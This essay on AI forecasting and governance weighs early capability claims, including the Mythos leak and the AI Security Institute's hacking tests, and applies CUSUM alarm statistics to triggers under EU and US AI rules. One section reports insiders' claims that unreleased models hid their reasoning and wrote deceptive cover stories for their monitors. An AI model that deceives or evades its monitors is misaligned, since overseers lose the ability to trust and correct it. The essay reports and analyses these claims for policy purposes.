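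Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Nusca reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing" and that Weil's post soon disappeared.

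The claim became false when "listed as open" turned into "unsolved". A test result loses its conditions in a similar way when staff repeat it to one another. This claim was unusually easy to check because anyone could look up the papers. Bloom was still impressed by GPT-5's ability to search the literature.

The October 2025 retraction was a poor guide to what AI would do next, because AI soon did more than find other people's proofs. Mills reports that within about 13 months, an unreleased Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

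An embarrassing retraction should have lowered a forecaster's trust in OpenAI's next social media post much more than their forecast for the field, because companies exaggerate both when progress is fast and when it is slow. Suppose a forecaster had given a 30% chance that AI would solve a major open problem within about a year. If the retraction was 50% likely in a world where AI would succeed and 60% likely in one where it wouldn't, the forecast should have fallen only to about 26%.

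### The Mythos leak

Some claims about Claude Mythos in Anthropic's leaked draft of March 2026 held up better than others. The draft said that Anthropic had finished training the model, that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and that later models would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could cope with. Nolan asked Anthropic about the draft on the day of the leak, and the company confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change".

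On 7 April, Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos for organizations that defend important software. It said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic published technical details for some of them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests within about a week. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

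The security institute's results support the claim of a lead, though people could disagree about whether 22 steps against 16 is "far ahead". They don't settle the claim about defenders, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the tests didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The programmer Simon Willison nevertheless judged in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that the tests backed up Anthropic's claims.

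The results also went out of date quickly. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain that improvement. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

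### Right about the model, wrong about the shares

Investors reacted before these tests. By 15:15 GMT on 27 March, the day after the leak, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had fallen by more than 5%, and Tenable by 8.3%, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details*. Shares in the sector had also fallen in February, when Anthropic released a tool that scans code for flaws.

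Some people doubted the logic from the start. Maliarenko quotes a fund manager invested in several of these companies, who asked whether a new cyber threat wouldn't give the best security companies more work. The bank Berenberg argued that the functions under discussion were not new in principle and expected only incremental improvements.

Share prices fell again two days after the official preview. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports losses that day of 7.5% for CrowdStrike and 11.4% for Zscaler, although analysts' mixed views of Zscaler may have contributed to its fall. A second fall would be expected if investors had only partly believed the leak and the announcement then removed some of their doubt. So there is little sign that they trusted the leaked claims too much.

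Investors may have been wrong about what the claims meant for security companies. CrowdStrike's shares rose 64% in May, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto reached record prices, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). A managing director at the bank Mizuho said that "people came to their senses" and realized that the new models could increase demand for security. Privette (2026) calculates in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* that a group of 13 large security companies had gained 64.4% from the start of the year to 2 November.

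The recovery doesn't prove that the March prices were unreasonable, because investors had also become keener on AI companies in general. But the episode shows that judging a model's capabilities correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision. Investors who sold were right that Mythos was a large advance and still lost money, while anyone who bought the shares on Berenberg's advice that little had changed would have done well, even though Berenberg seems to have underestimated the model. An official can likewise be right to believe a leak about a model's hacking ability and then choose a restriction that mostly hinders the people who would use the model for defense.

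### Why the public record runs late

Early scores can make a model look better than it is, but the public often underestimates what the most capable models can do, because it hasn't seen them. Anthropic finished training Mythos before the leak, so for some time outsiders could test only weaker models.

Estimates of AI capabilities can lag even after outsiders get access to the models. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An official who planned around the first estimate would have expected hacking ability to multiply by about 2.8 in a year, compared with about 5.9 under the second. It isn't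 yet clear whether the latest results mark a faster trend or a single jump.

Some models never reach outside testers. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic's staff used it heavily and found it noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than before because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements, so even a developer's own record of its models' capabilities may become outdated.

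Flattering scores and late disclosure affect different questions, so forecasters can't assume that the two errors cancel out. The announced score for a new model probably overstates how well it will work for customers, while the best public score probably understates what the most capable model in any laboratory can do. With OpenAI's o3, customers got a weaker model than the December score suggested, but for four months OpenAI had a stronger system than anything the public could use.

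A policy trigger for releasing a model can use tests of the version the company intends to release, but a trigger for theft of the weights or for internal use by staff has to cover models that may have no public score. Someone who has learned from o3 to discount every announcement could easily discount a rumor about an internal model too, even though public evidence is more likely to understate what such a model can do.

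### The warning of 24 November 2026

The main claims in Mills's article about worried employees concern internal models of this kind. The sources said that recent advances in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research had shocked researchers, and that the resulting models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced models reportedly sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems.

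However, the article says that internal models do not yet far exceed human intellect in virtually every field.

The article draws on more than two dozen sources, including people outside the companies, but it doesn't specify how many of them had used the models themselves or how many were describing the same few test results. "Many employees" could mean 50 people or 1,000. The article also doesn't describe the failed tests, so readers can't tell whether a model broke out of a strong system or a deliberately weak one.

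Neither company denied the report in the replies that Mills quotes. An OpenAI spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

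The lack of a denial is only weak evidence for the employees' account, because both companies had been warning about these risks in public for months and a denial would have looked odd even if the account was inaccurate. Anthropic's delay is more informative because the company gave something up by delaying, but the delay concerned security rather than the claim that nobody could control the model.

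Other evidence supports parts of the article's account. The Riemann proof shows that at least one unreleased model was extremely capable, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that unreleased models had already caused harm outside a laboratory. This evidence makes the article more believable but does not confirm its central claim that some models are too dangerous to release.

The employees' warning would be hard to test. If Anthropic releases one of these models next summer and nothing terrible happens, the employees may have been wrong, or the company may have spent the intervening months fixing what worried them. If the company never releases the model, the reason could be the danger or the expense of running it. An official who wants to learn from the article would do better to look for a narrower claim, such as "this model evaded its monitor in at least one internal test last month", which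 could be checked against the developer's records.

### Why six cases don't give a base rate

Of the five older claims, only the Mythos leak mostly held up. Five claims are too few to reliably estimate how often early claims are true. Even if they had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 72%.

These cases are also far from a random sample, because people remember them, as they do LK-99, for the drama. Correct claims about modest improvements are missing, and so are false rumors that nobody could check. These omissions bias the rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

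Counting how many early claims held up would be difficult even with a complete list. OpenAI's o3 score was accurate for one version of the model under one set of conditions, so one judge might count the claim as true and another as false. The Mythos draft made at least three claims, and outside testers have confirmed only some of them. The six cases cover leaks, official scores, a social media post and anonymous interviews, which probably have quite different track records of accuracy.

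A public register could solve many of these problems if its staff recorded claims before anyone knew how they would turn out. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the nearest existing example, an AI incident monitor that was not designed for this purpose. The monitor's entry on the Mythos leak, *Anthropic AI Model Leak Triggers Cybersecurity Risks and Stock Market Fallout*, has no field for whether the claims about Mythos proved correct. Its AI-generated summary states that the leak led to attempted misuse by hacking groups, while the explanation below, also AI-generated, states that no harm had occurred. Nolan's article mentioned, as background, earlier attacks that used other Claude models, and the summary may have confused these with the leak.

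A more useful register would give each claim its own entry on the day it appeared. Staff would copy the exact words and record the model and version, how the claim became public, and which test conditions were missing. They would then write a question with a deadline, such as "By 30 June, will an outside tester report that this model completed a 32-step network attack without human help?" Someone who hadn't chosen the claim should judge the answer. For the o3 score, separate questions about the December version and the released version would have avoided most of the later argument.

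The staff would also need a rule for which claims to include, or they would end up with another list of famous successes and failures. They might include every claim about an unreleased model that appeared in any of ten chosen publications, however dull.

The register would need about 96 resolved claims to estimate the share that hold up to within ten percentage points, if that share is near 50%. Finding out whether leaks are less reliable than company announcements would take more. If 50% of leaks and 70% of announcements held up, researchers would need about 93 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

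Unchecked claims should stay in the count. Suppose the register has 100 claims, outsiders check 60 of them, and 30 hold up. Reporting a 50% success rate would assume that the unchecked claims are about as reliable as the checked ones, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Developers may be least willing to allow checks that would disprove a flattering claim or confirm an alarming one.

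With enough entries in the register, a forecaster could avoid some of the guesswork about hidden tests. If 40% of comparable leaks had held up, 40% would be a sensible starting estimate for a new leak of the same kind, because that figure would already reflect how leakers choose what to release. The forecaster could then adjust it for anything unusual, such as a source with a good record or a claim much more dramatic than the rest. This would work only while leakers and companies behaved as they had before. The register itself might change their behavior, since a company with a published record of exaggeration would have a reason to be more careful.

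## What waiting costs and what false alarms cost

A register of past claims would help a forecaster judge a single leak. But an official who watches a developer for months keeps receiving weak evidence, and no single piece settles the matter. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after something changes without raising too many false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists epidemics, power networks and internet traffic among its uses.

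### The CUSUM rule

The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It uses the logarithm of each likelihood ratio, so that evidence can be added up instead of multiplied. Evidence for a change gives a positive number, and evidence against it gives a negative one. The rule has four steps:

1. Start a running score at zero.
2. After each observation, add the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.
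3. If the score has fallen below zero, put it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a height h, chosen in advance.

Without the third step, a quiet year could push the score down to −25, and evidence of a real change would have to make up those 25 points before it counted.

Suppose an office tests a developer's newest model every week. Results vary by luck along a bell curve, and a dangerous new ability would raise the average by one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). If x is the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds the old average, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio is x − 0.5. The additions therefore average −0.5 a week before the ability appears and +0.5 afterward. The second figure is the information per observation, here 0.5 units a week. In this invented run, the ability appears in week 4 and h is 4.6:

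| Week | Result (x) | Added | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 1.9 | +1.4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 5.4 (alarm) |

No single week's result would have been convincing on its own. Even the best result, in week 6, has a likelihood ratio of only about 4.5, and a model without the ability would do that well about one week in 44.

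The choice of h sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay:

mean time between false alarms ≥ e^h

average delay ≈ h / information per observation

To limit false alarms to one per 100 weeks, the office sets h to the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. Dividing h by 0.5 gives a delay of about 9 weeks. If the office tolerates one false alarm per 20 weeks, h is 3.0 and the delay is about 6 weeks.

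| False alarms at most once every | h | Delay with 0.5 units a week | Delay with 1 unit a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 3.0 | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 100 weeks | 4.6 | 9 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 weeks | 6.9 | 14 weeks | 7 weeks |

Making false alarms ten times rarer always adds the same delay, 4.6 weeks in this example. Better evidence helps more than lowering the alarm threshold, because doubling the weekly information halves the delay without adding false alarms.

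The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms have to be very rare, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. But the formulas are approximations, and e^h is only a guaranteed minimum for the average time between false alarms. For bell-curve results like these and a height of 4.6, a more exact calculation gives about 600 weeks between false alarms. An office that simulated its own test could use a lower height, which would cut the delay to about 6 weeks while keeping to one false alarm per 100 weeks.

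### Choosing how long to wait

The earlier cost rule covers a single decision, so it doesn't give the right height for a score that runs for years. Suppose each false alarm costs F, each week of delay costs D, and a real change comes about once every T weeks. Under the approximate formulas, total costs are lowest when:

mean time between false alarms = F × T × information per week / D

Suppose F is 20, the cost of the earlier temporary restriction, and real changes come about once a year. The best setting is then one false alarm per 104 weeks if a week of delay costs 5, and one per 21 weeks if it costs 25. The two settings in the worked example therefore suit officials whose estimates of the cost of delay differ by a factor of five.

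The delay in this formula depends on the logarithm of these costs, so it is not very sensitive to them. Someone who thinks false alarms are twice as costly should accept only 1.4 more weeks of delay. An official who wants to wait three months longer than a colleague because of false alarms would have to think them several hundred times as costly as the colleague does.

### How much AI changes in nine weeks

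METR tracks the progress of AI models by their time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that AI agents usually finish them several times faster than people.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the estimates on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.5 in nine weeks. If the best model could do 40-hour tasks when the dangerous ability appeared, its successors might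 do 60-hour tasks by the time of the alarm nine weeks later. With the six-week delay, they would do tasks of about 52 hours.

METR says that the evaluation itself usually takes at least a week or two, and that publication can come much later. Adding two weeks for the evaluation to the nine weeks raises the growth to about 1.6 times.

An official could not detect growth of this size from one measurement. METR (2026) warned in January that its estimates had typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and that the latest ones were even more uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. It fell to about 7 hours when METR (2026) left out the publicly available ones.

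The doubling time is much more certain, because it comes from many models whose time horizons range from seconds to hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data while allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error of that size would change the nine-week growth factor only to about 1.45 or 1.6. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which used older METR data, put the doubling time at about 4.3 months, which would make the growth factor 1.4. In that analysis, four different growth curves fitted the past equally well but gave very different forecasts, though the differences matter less over nine weeks than over several years.

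A smooth trend can also hide jumps. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. Steady doubling every 3.6 months would have raised it only to about 8. The margins of error are wide, so some of the jump may be noise. A nine-week delay may make almost no difference if no new model is released during it, but could matter far more than average if a major one is.

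It is harder to say what a time horizon 1.5 times as long means in practice. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, multiplying task length by the same factor came closer to adding the same amount of difficulty, so this unevenness matters less for today's best models.

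The larger doubt is whether the tasks represent real work. METR uses mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from METR's measurements overstate the length of real tasks that models can do 80% of the time, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. A constant factor would not affect the doubling time, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. For a trigger about hacking, a better guide may be the UK AI Security Institute's February estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, which implies growth of about 1.4 times in nine weeks.

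None of these figures measures harm. A model with a time horizon 1.5 times as long might be no more dangerous, or it might be the first that can complete an attack.

### When hidden results push the score up

CUSUM's guarantee depends on the score tending to fall when nothing has changed, but selective reporting can make it tend to rise. Suppose the office can't test the model itself. The developer's staff run five independent tests a week, and only the best result becomes public. Even without the new ability, the best of five results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the old average. After subtracting the usual 0.5, the office adds an average of about 0.66 to the score each week. The score reaches 4.6 and triggers a false alarm in about eight weeks on average, although the office thinks it has limited false alarms to one per 100 weeks.

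A little selection is enough to cause false alarms. If staff run three tests a week and the best result leaks, a false alarm comes about every 13 weeks. With two tests a week, one comes about every 33 weeks.

Raising the alarm height, h, hardly helps. Setting h to 9.2 should limit false alarms to one per 10,000 weeks, or nearly two centuries. But if the office sees only the best of five tests, the first false alarm still arrives after about 15 weeks. This selection makes the score drift upward by itself, so the time to a false alarm grows only in proportion to h.

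The office could correct for selection if it knew how many tests the developer ran. With five tests, it should subtract about 1.66 each week, halfway between the expected best result without the ability (1.16) and with it (2.16). But if it subtracts 1.66 when the developer ran only one test, the score tends to fall even after the ability appears, and the alarm takes more than 40 years on average to go off. Heavily discounting all leaks can therefore make an alarm useless, just as taking them at face value can by causing too many false alarms.

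Outside testing doesn't always solve this problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can't work out a likelihood ratio from a redacted result, but they know the result exists, whereas readers of a leak usually don't know what evidence was left out.

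### What tornado warnings show about lost trust

If real changes come once a year, an office that accepts one false alarm per 20 weeks will have about 2.6 false alarms for every true one, so 72% of its alarms will be false. Similarly, about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, and researchers have studied whether this leads people to ignore them.

The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different shares of false warnings. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, with other measured factors held constant. But places with many false warnings may also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure.

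In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of tornado warnings were false in 2011, a year of devastating tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the forecaster James Spann was certain the high false-alarm rate "killed people".

*Cry Wolf Effect?*, which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, is more skeptical that false alarms make the public complacent. Its findings conflict with earlier research, possibly because people are poor judges of how often warnings fail. Survey evidence suggests that a county's actual false-alarm rate doesn't predict what residents think the rate is, though it does predict how they respond to warnings. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado passes two miles away, some may think the warning was right, while others may think they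 took shelter for nothing.

In the earlier formula, the cost of a false alarm can include lost trust. Suppose each false alarm makes a developer 10 percentage points more likely to evade or delay the next justified restriction, and that such evasion or delay would cost 50. Each false alarm then costs 25 instead of 20, and the office should wait about three days longer before raising the alarm. If lost trust made false alarms ten times as costly, the office should wait almost five weeks longer. Lost trust can therefore justify a somewhat higher alarm height, but only a very large effect would justify months of waiting.

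The tornado research also found that false alarms increased casualties about as much as longer notice reduced them. The weather service therefore could not save lives just by issuing more or fewer warnings, and needed better information, like the office in the worked example.

I would apply the direction of the tornado result to AI, but not the percentages. Thousands of households decide separately whether to take shelter, while an AI trigger may bind a handful of companies that have lawyers and can't ignore an order. Those companies are more likely to respond to false alarms by lobbying for higher thresholds or sharing less evidence. People near a tornado warning also usually learn within about an hour whether it was right. An office that restricts an AI model may never learn whether its alarm was right, so it could lose trust over justified alarms or keep trust despite unjustified ones.

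### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The World Health Organization declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza on 11 June 2009. Most infections turned out to be mild, and governments had bought far more vaccine than people wanted. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about six million people. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear.

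The WHO's condition for declaring a pandemic in 2009 depended on how widely the H1N1 flu virus was spreading, and the virus met it. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide. A later study led by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. An independent review chaired by the physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of malfeasance at the WHO but criticized the lack of a consistent measure of severity.

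The virus had spread, as the alarm indicated, so the episode is a poor example of a false alarm in the strict sense. Governments had attached an expensive response to the alarm without knowing how severe the disease would be. AI triggers can have the same fault. A model may reach a score on a hacking test, and officials may still regret the restriction it triggered because the score turned out to be weak evidence about real attacks. They would then blame the alarm, although the mistake was in choosing the threshold.

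Influenza also shows the value of being able to reverse a precaution. France cancelled part of its vaccine order, about 50 million doses, once the disease looked milder. A restriction on an AI model can be easier to lift than a vaccine order is to cancel, but evidence that the restriction is unnecessary may come more slowly than evidence that a flu is mild. Doctors see flu patients recover within weeks, even if no one has planned a study.

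### Early 2020

The opposite mistake, waiting too long, did more harm. On 23 January 2020 the WHO's emergency committee was split on whether the new coronavirus was an international emergency, and the WHO declared one a week later. When it first called the outbreak a pandemic, on 11 March, it had reports of more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

Britain imposed its first lockdown on 23 March 2020. The country's public inquiry reported in 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000 people. That figure comes from a model and depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, since many were already staying at home. A large effect is still plausible, because the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that infections had been doubling every three to four days before the lockdown, so they roughly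 quadrupled in a week.

At METR's rate, AI time horizons would take more than seven months to quadruple. An official who treats each week of delay like a week in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, will therefore greatly overestimate the harm that waiting usually does. AI time horizons also grow only when a developer builds a better model, whereas infections spread on their own.

The comparison is closer for harms that spread by themselves or can't be undone. If thieves copy a model's weights in the second week of a nine-week delay, the alarm comes too late to protect that model. AI progress could also speed itself up if models take over more of the research, and METR's doubling time might then be much too long.

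The coronavirus evidence was easier to check than most leaks about AI. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in the second week of January, so laboratories elsewhere could build their own tests. By March, Britain's problem was more that it acted slowly than that it lacked evidence the virus was dangerous. CUSUM's formulas leave out the delay between having evidence and acting on it, and officials can shorten that delay without lowering their standards of evidence. OpenAI could add controls to Astra within a day because it had a framework and its own staff to carry it out.

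In the worked example, a government that needs four weeks to convene a committee after the alarm would have to accept about seven times as many false alarms to recover those four weeks.

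## Who may trigger a rule, on what evidence, and how it can be manipulated

A government can lose weeks after an alarm if nobody has settled who may act on it or what evidence they need. Several recent AI laws and agreements settle at least part of this. Most apply to incidents, in which something has already gone wrong, so they often don't cover a leak about what a model can do.

| Rule | Who can start it | Evidence needed | Deadline | Could a leak count? |
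|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, expert alerts | A majority of a 60-member panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk | Two weeks for the AI Office to decide | Yes |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Reasonable suspicion that its model caused serious harm | 2 to 15 days | Only by alerting the developer to an incident |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, though anyone may send a report | An incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | As a public report, which officials may ignore |
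| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, though anyone may send a report | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Yes, if it contains the necessary facts |
| White House accord | The company | None specified | None for responding to a danger | No |

### Europe's expert alerts

The EU's rule is the one a leak could most easily trigger. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, lets a scientific panel send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. It must give facts and reasons, but it may use any information it considers relevant and doesn't need a test result or a named source.

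The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure. Any member may start preparing an alert, but at least 31 must vote to issue it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, which range from demanding documents to making a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Those two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, so a hesitant office could delay for much longer.

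With the support of only 20 members, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, although the AI Office must agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. Requiring fewer votes for a milder step fits the earlier ladder of responses, and after a leak it would often make sense for the panel to ask for test records before voting on an alert. But only the expert leading the task and the contributors, normally two, may see the records. The other members would have to rely on their colleagues' account, so 31 votes might be based on only three people's reading of the evidence.

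Mills's article about worried employees is probably too vague to support an alert. Even a more specific leak might not support one, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A developer could argue that an unreleased model is therefore outside the panel's remit, even though leaks are most often about such models.

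The EU's other trigger depends on reports from developers. Companies that sign its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to report serious incidents to the AI Office. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

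### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds. Three involve actual harm caused by loss of control, a catastrophic risk that materializes, or tampering with a model. The fourth is a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

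A high score on a hacking test is not an incident under this law. The deceptive "cover stories" that Mills's sources described might not count either, because the law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. If a model deceived its monitors during ordinary work inside the company, the developer would have to report it only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

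Anyone may send the California office a report, including someone who has only read a leak. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Large developers must also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, keeps these summaries confidential. An official who reads a leak about an unreleased model could compare it with the developer's latest summary. New York will require similar summaries every three months unless its office agrees to another schedule, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. At the growth rate METR currently estimates, AI time horizons increase by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, so even a summary filed on time can be badly out of date.

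SB 53 also protects some employees who disclose dangers, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists. It also does not cover an engineer who hears about a frightening result but has no safety duties, though other California laws may protect that engineer.

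This gives some potential leakers a reason to go to an official first. That should produce better evidence, because an official who knows the source can ask how many tests the developer ran and what the other results were, which a newspaper's readers can't do. But the law sets no deadline for the attorney general to act on the answer, and an employee who hears nothing for two months may call a reporter.

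The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its reporting period is much shorter than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The second condition prevents a developer from delaying its report by never reaching a formal conclusion. It also means that a leak can start the 72-hour period. If a newspaper prints logs showing that a model escaped its developer's control and injured someone, the developer can't wait for an internal inquiry to finish before reporting it.

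New York's final RAISE Act does less for people who might supply such logs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it omits the whistleblower protection and outside audits that were in earlier drafts.

### Rules that wait for harm

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose eight criteria for this decision and compare the EU AI Act and SB 53 with them. They argue that rules requiring confirmed harm will miss some of the worst cases. For example, if thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may notice the theft but probably won't see what the thieves do next. By the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to contain it.

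California's law has this weakness, since theft of the weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. Under the EU code, the theft itself is a serious cybersecurity breach that the developer must report within five days. Gomez and Machado propose that authorities escalate immediately in a few cases, including stolen weights, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of the developer's control over a model. Under their proposal, authorities would also issue alerts about near misses that reveal a risk other developers may share.

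Their proposal still starts with an observed event. A rule needs to specify whether it covers a test showing that a model *could* help build a weapon or a user receiving that help. Gomez and Machado also found that some legal definitions are hard to apply under time pressure. They suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident occurs, much like the conditions in Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint.

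### The White House accord

The newest American agreement contains no trigger. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

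President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

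If a leak appeared in February, the accord would give no outsider the right to demand an answer. An auditor already inside the company could investigate the claim, and might do so faster than any process in the state laws. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, who has a reason to be lenient if they want another contract. Requiring the auditor's findings to be published, including any tests the company refused to allow, would make leniency harder to hide.

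### Access without published rules

US officials have intervened far more forcefully than the accord suggests. In June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and Sam Altman told staff that a small group of partners would get it first. The Information obtained details of a memo in which Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

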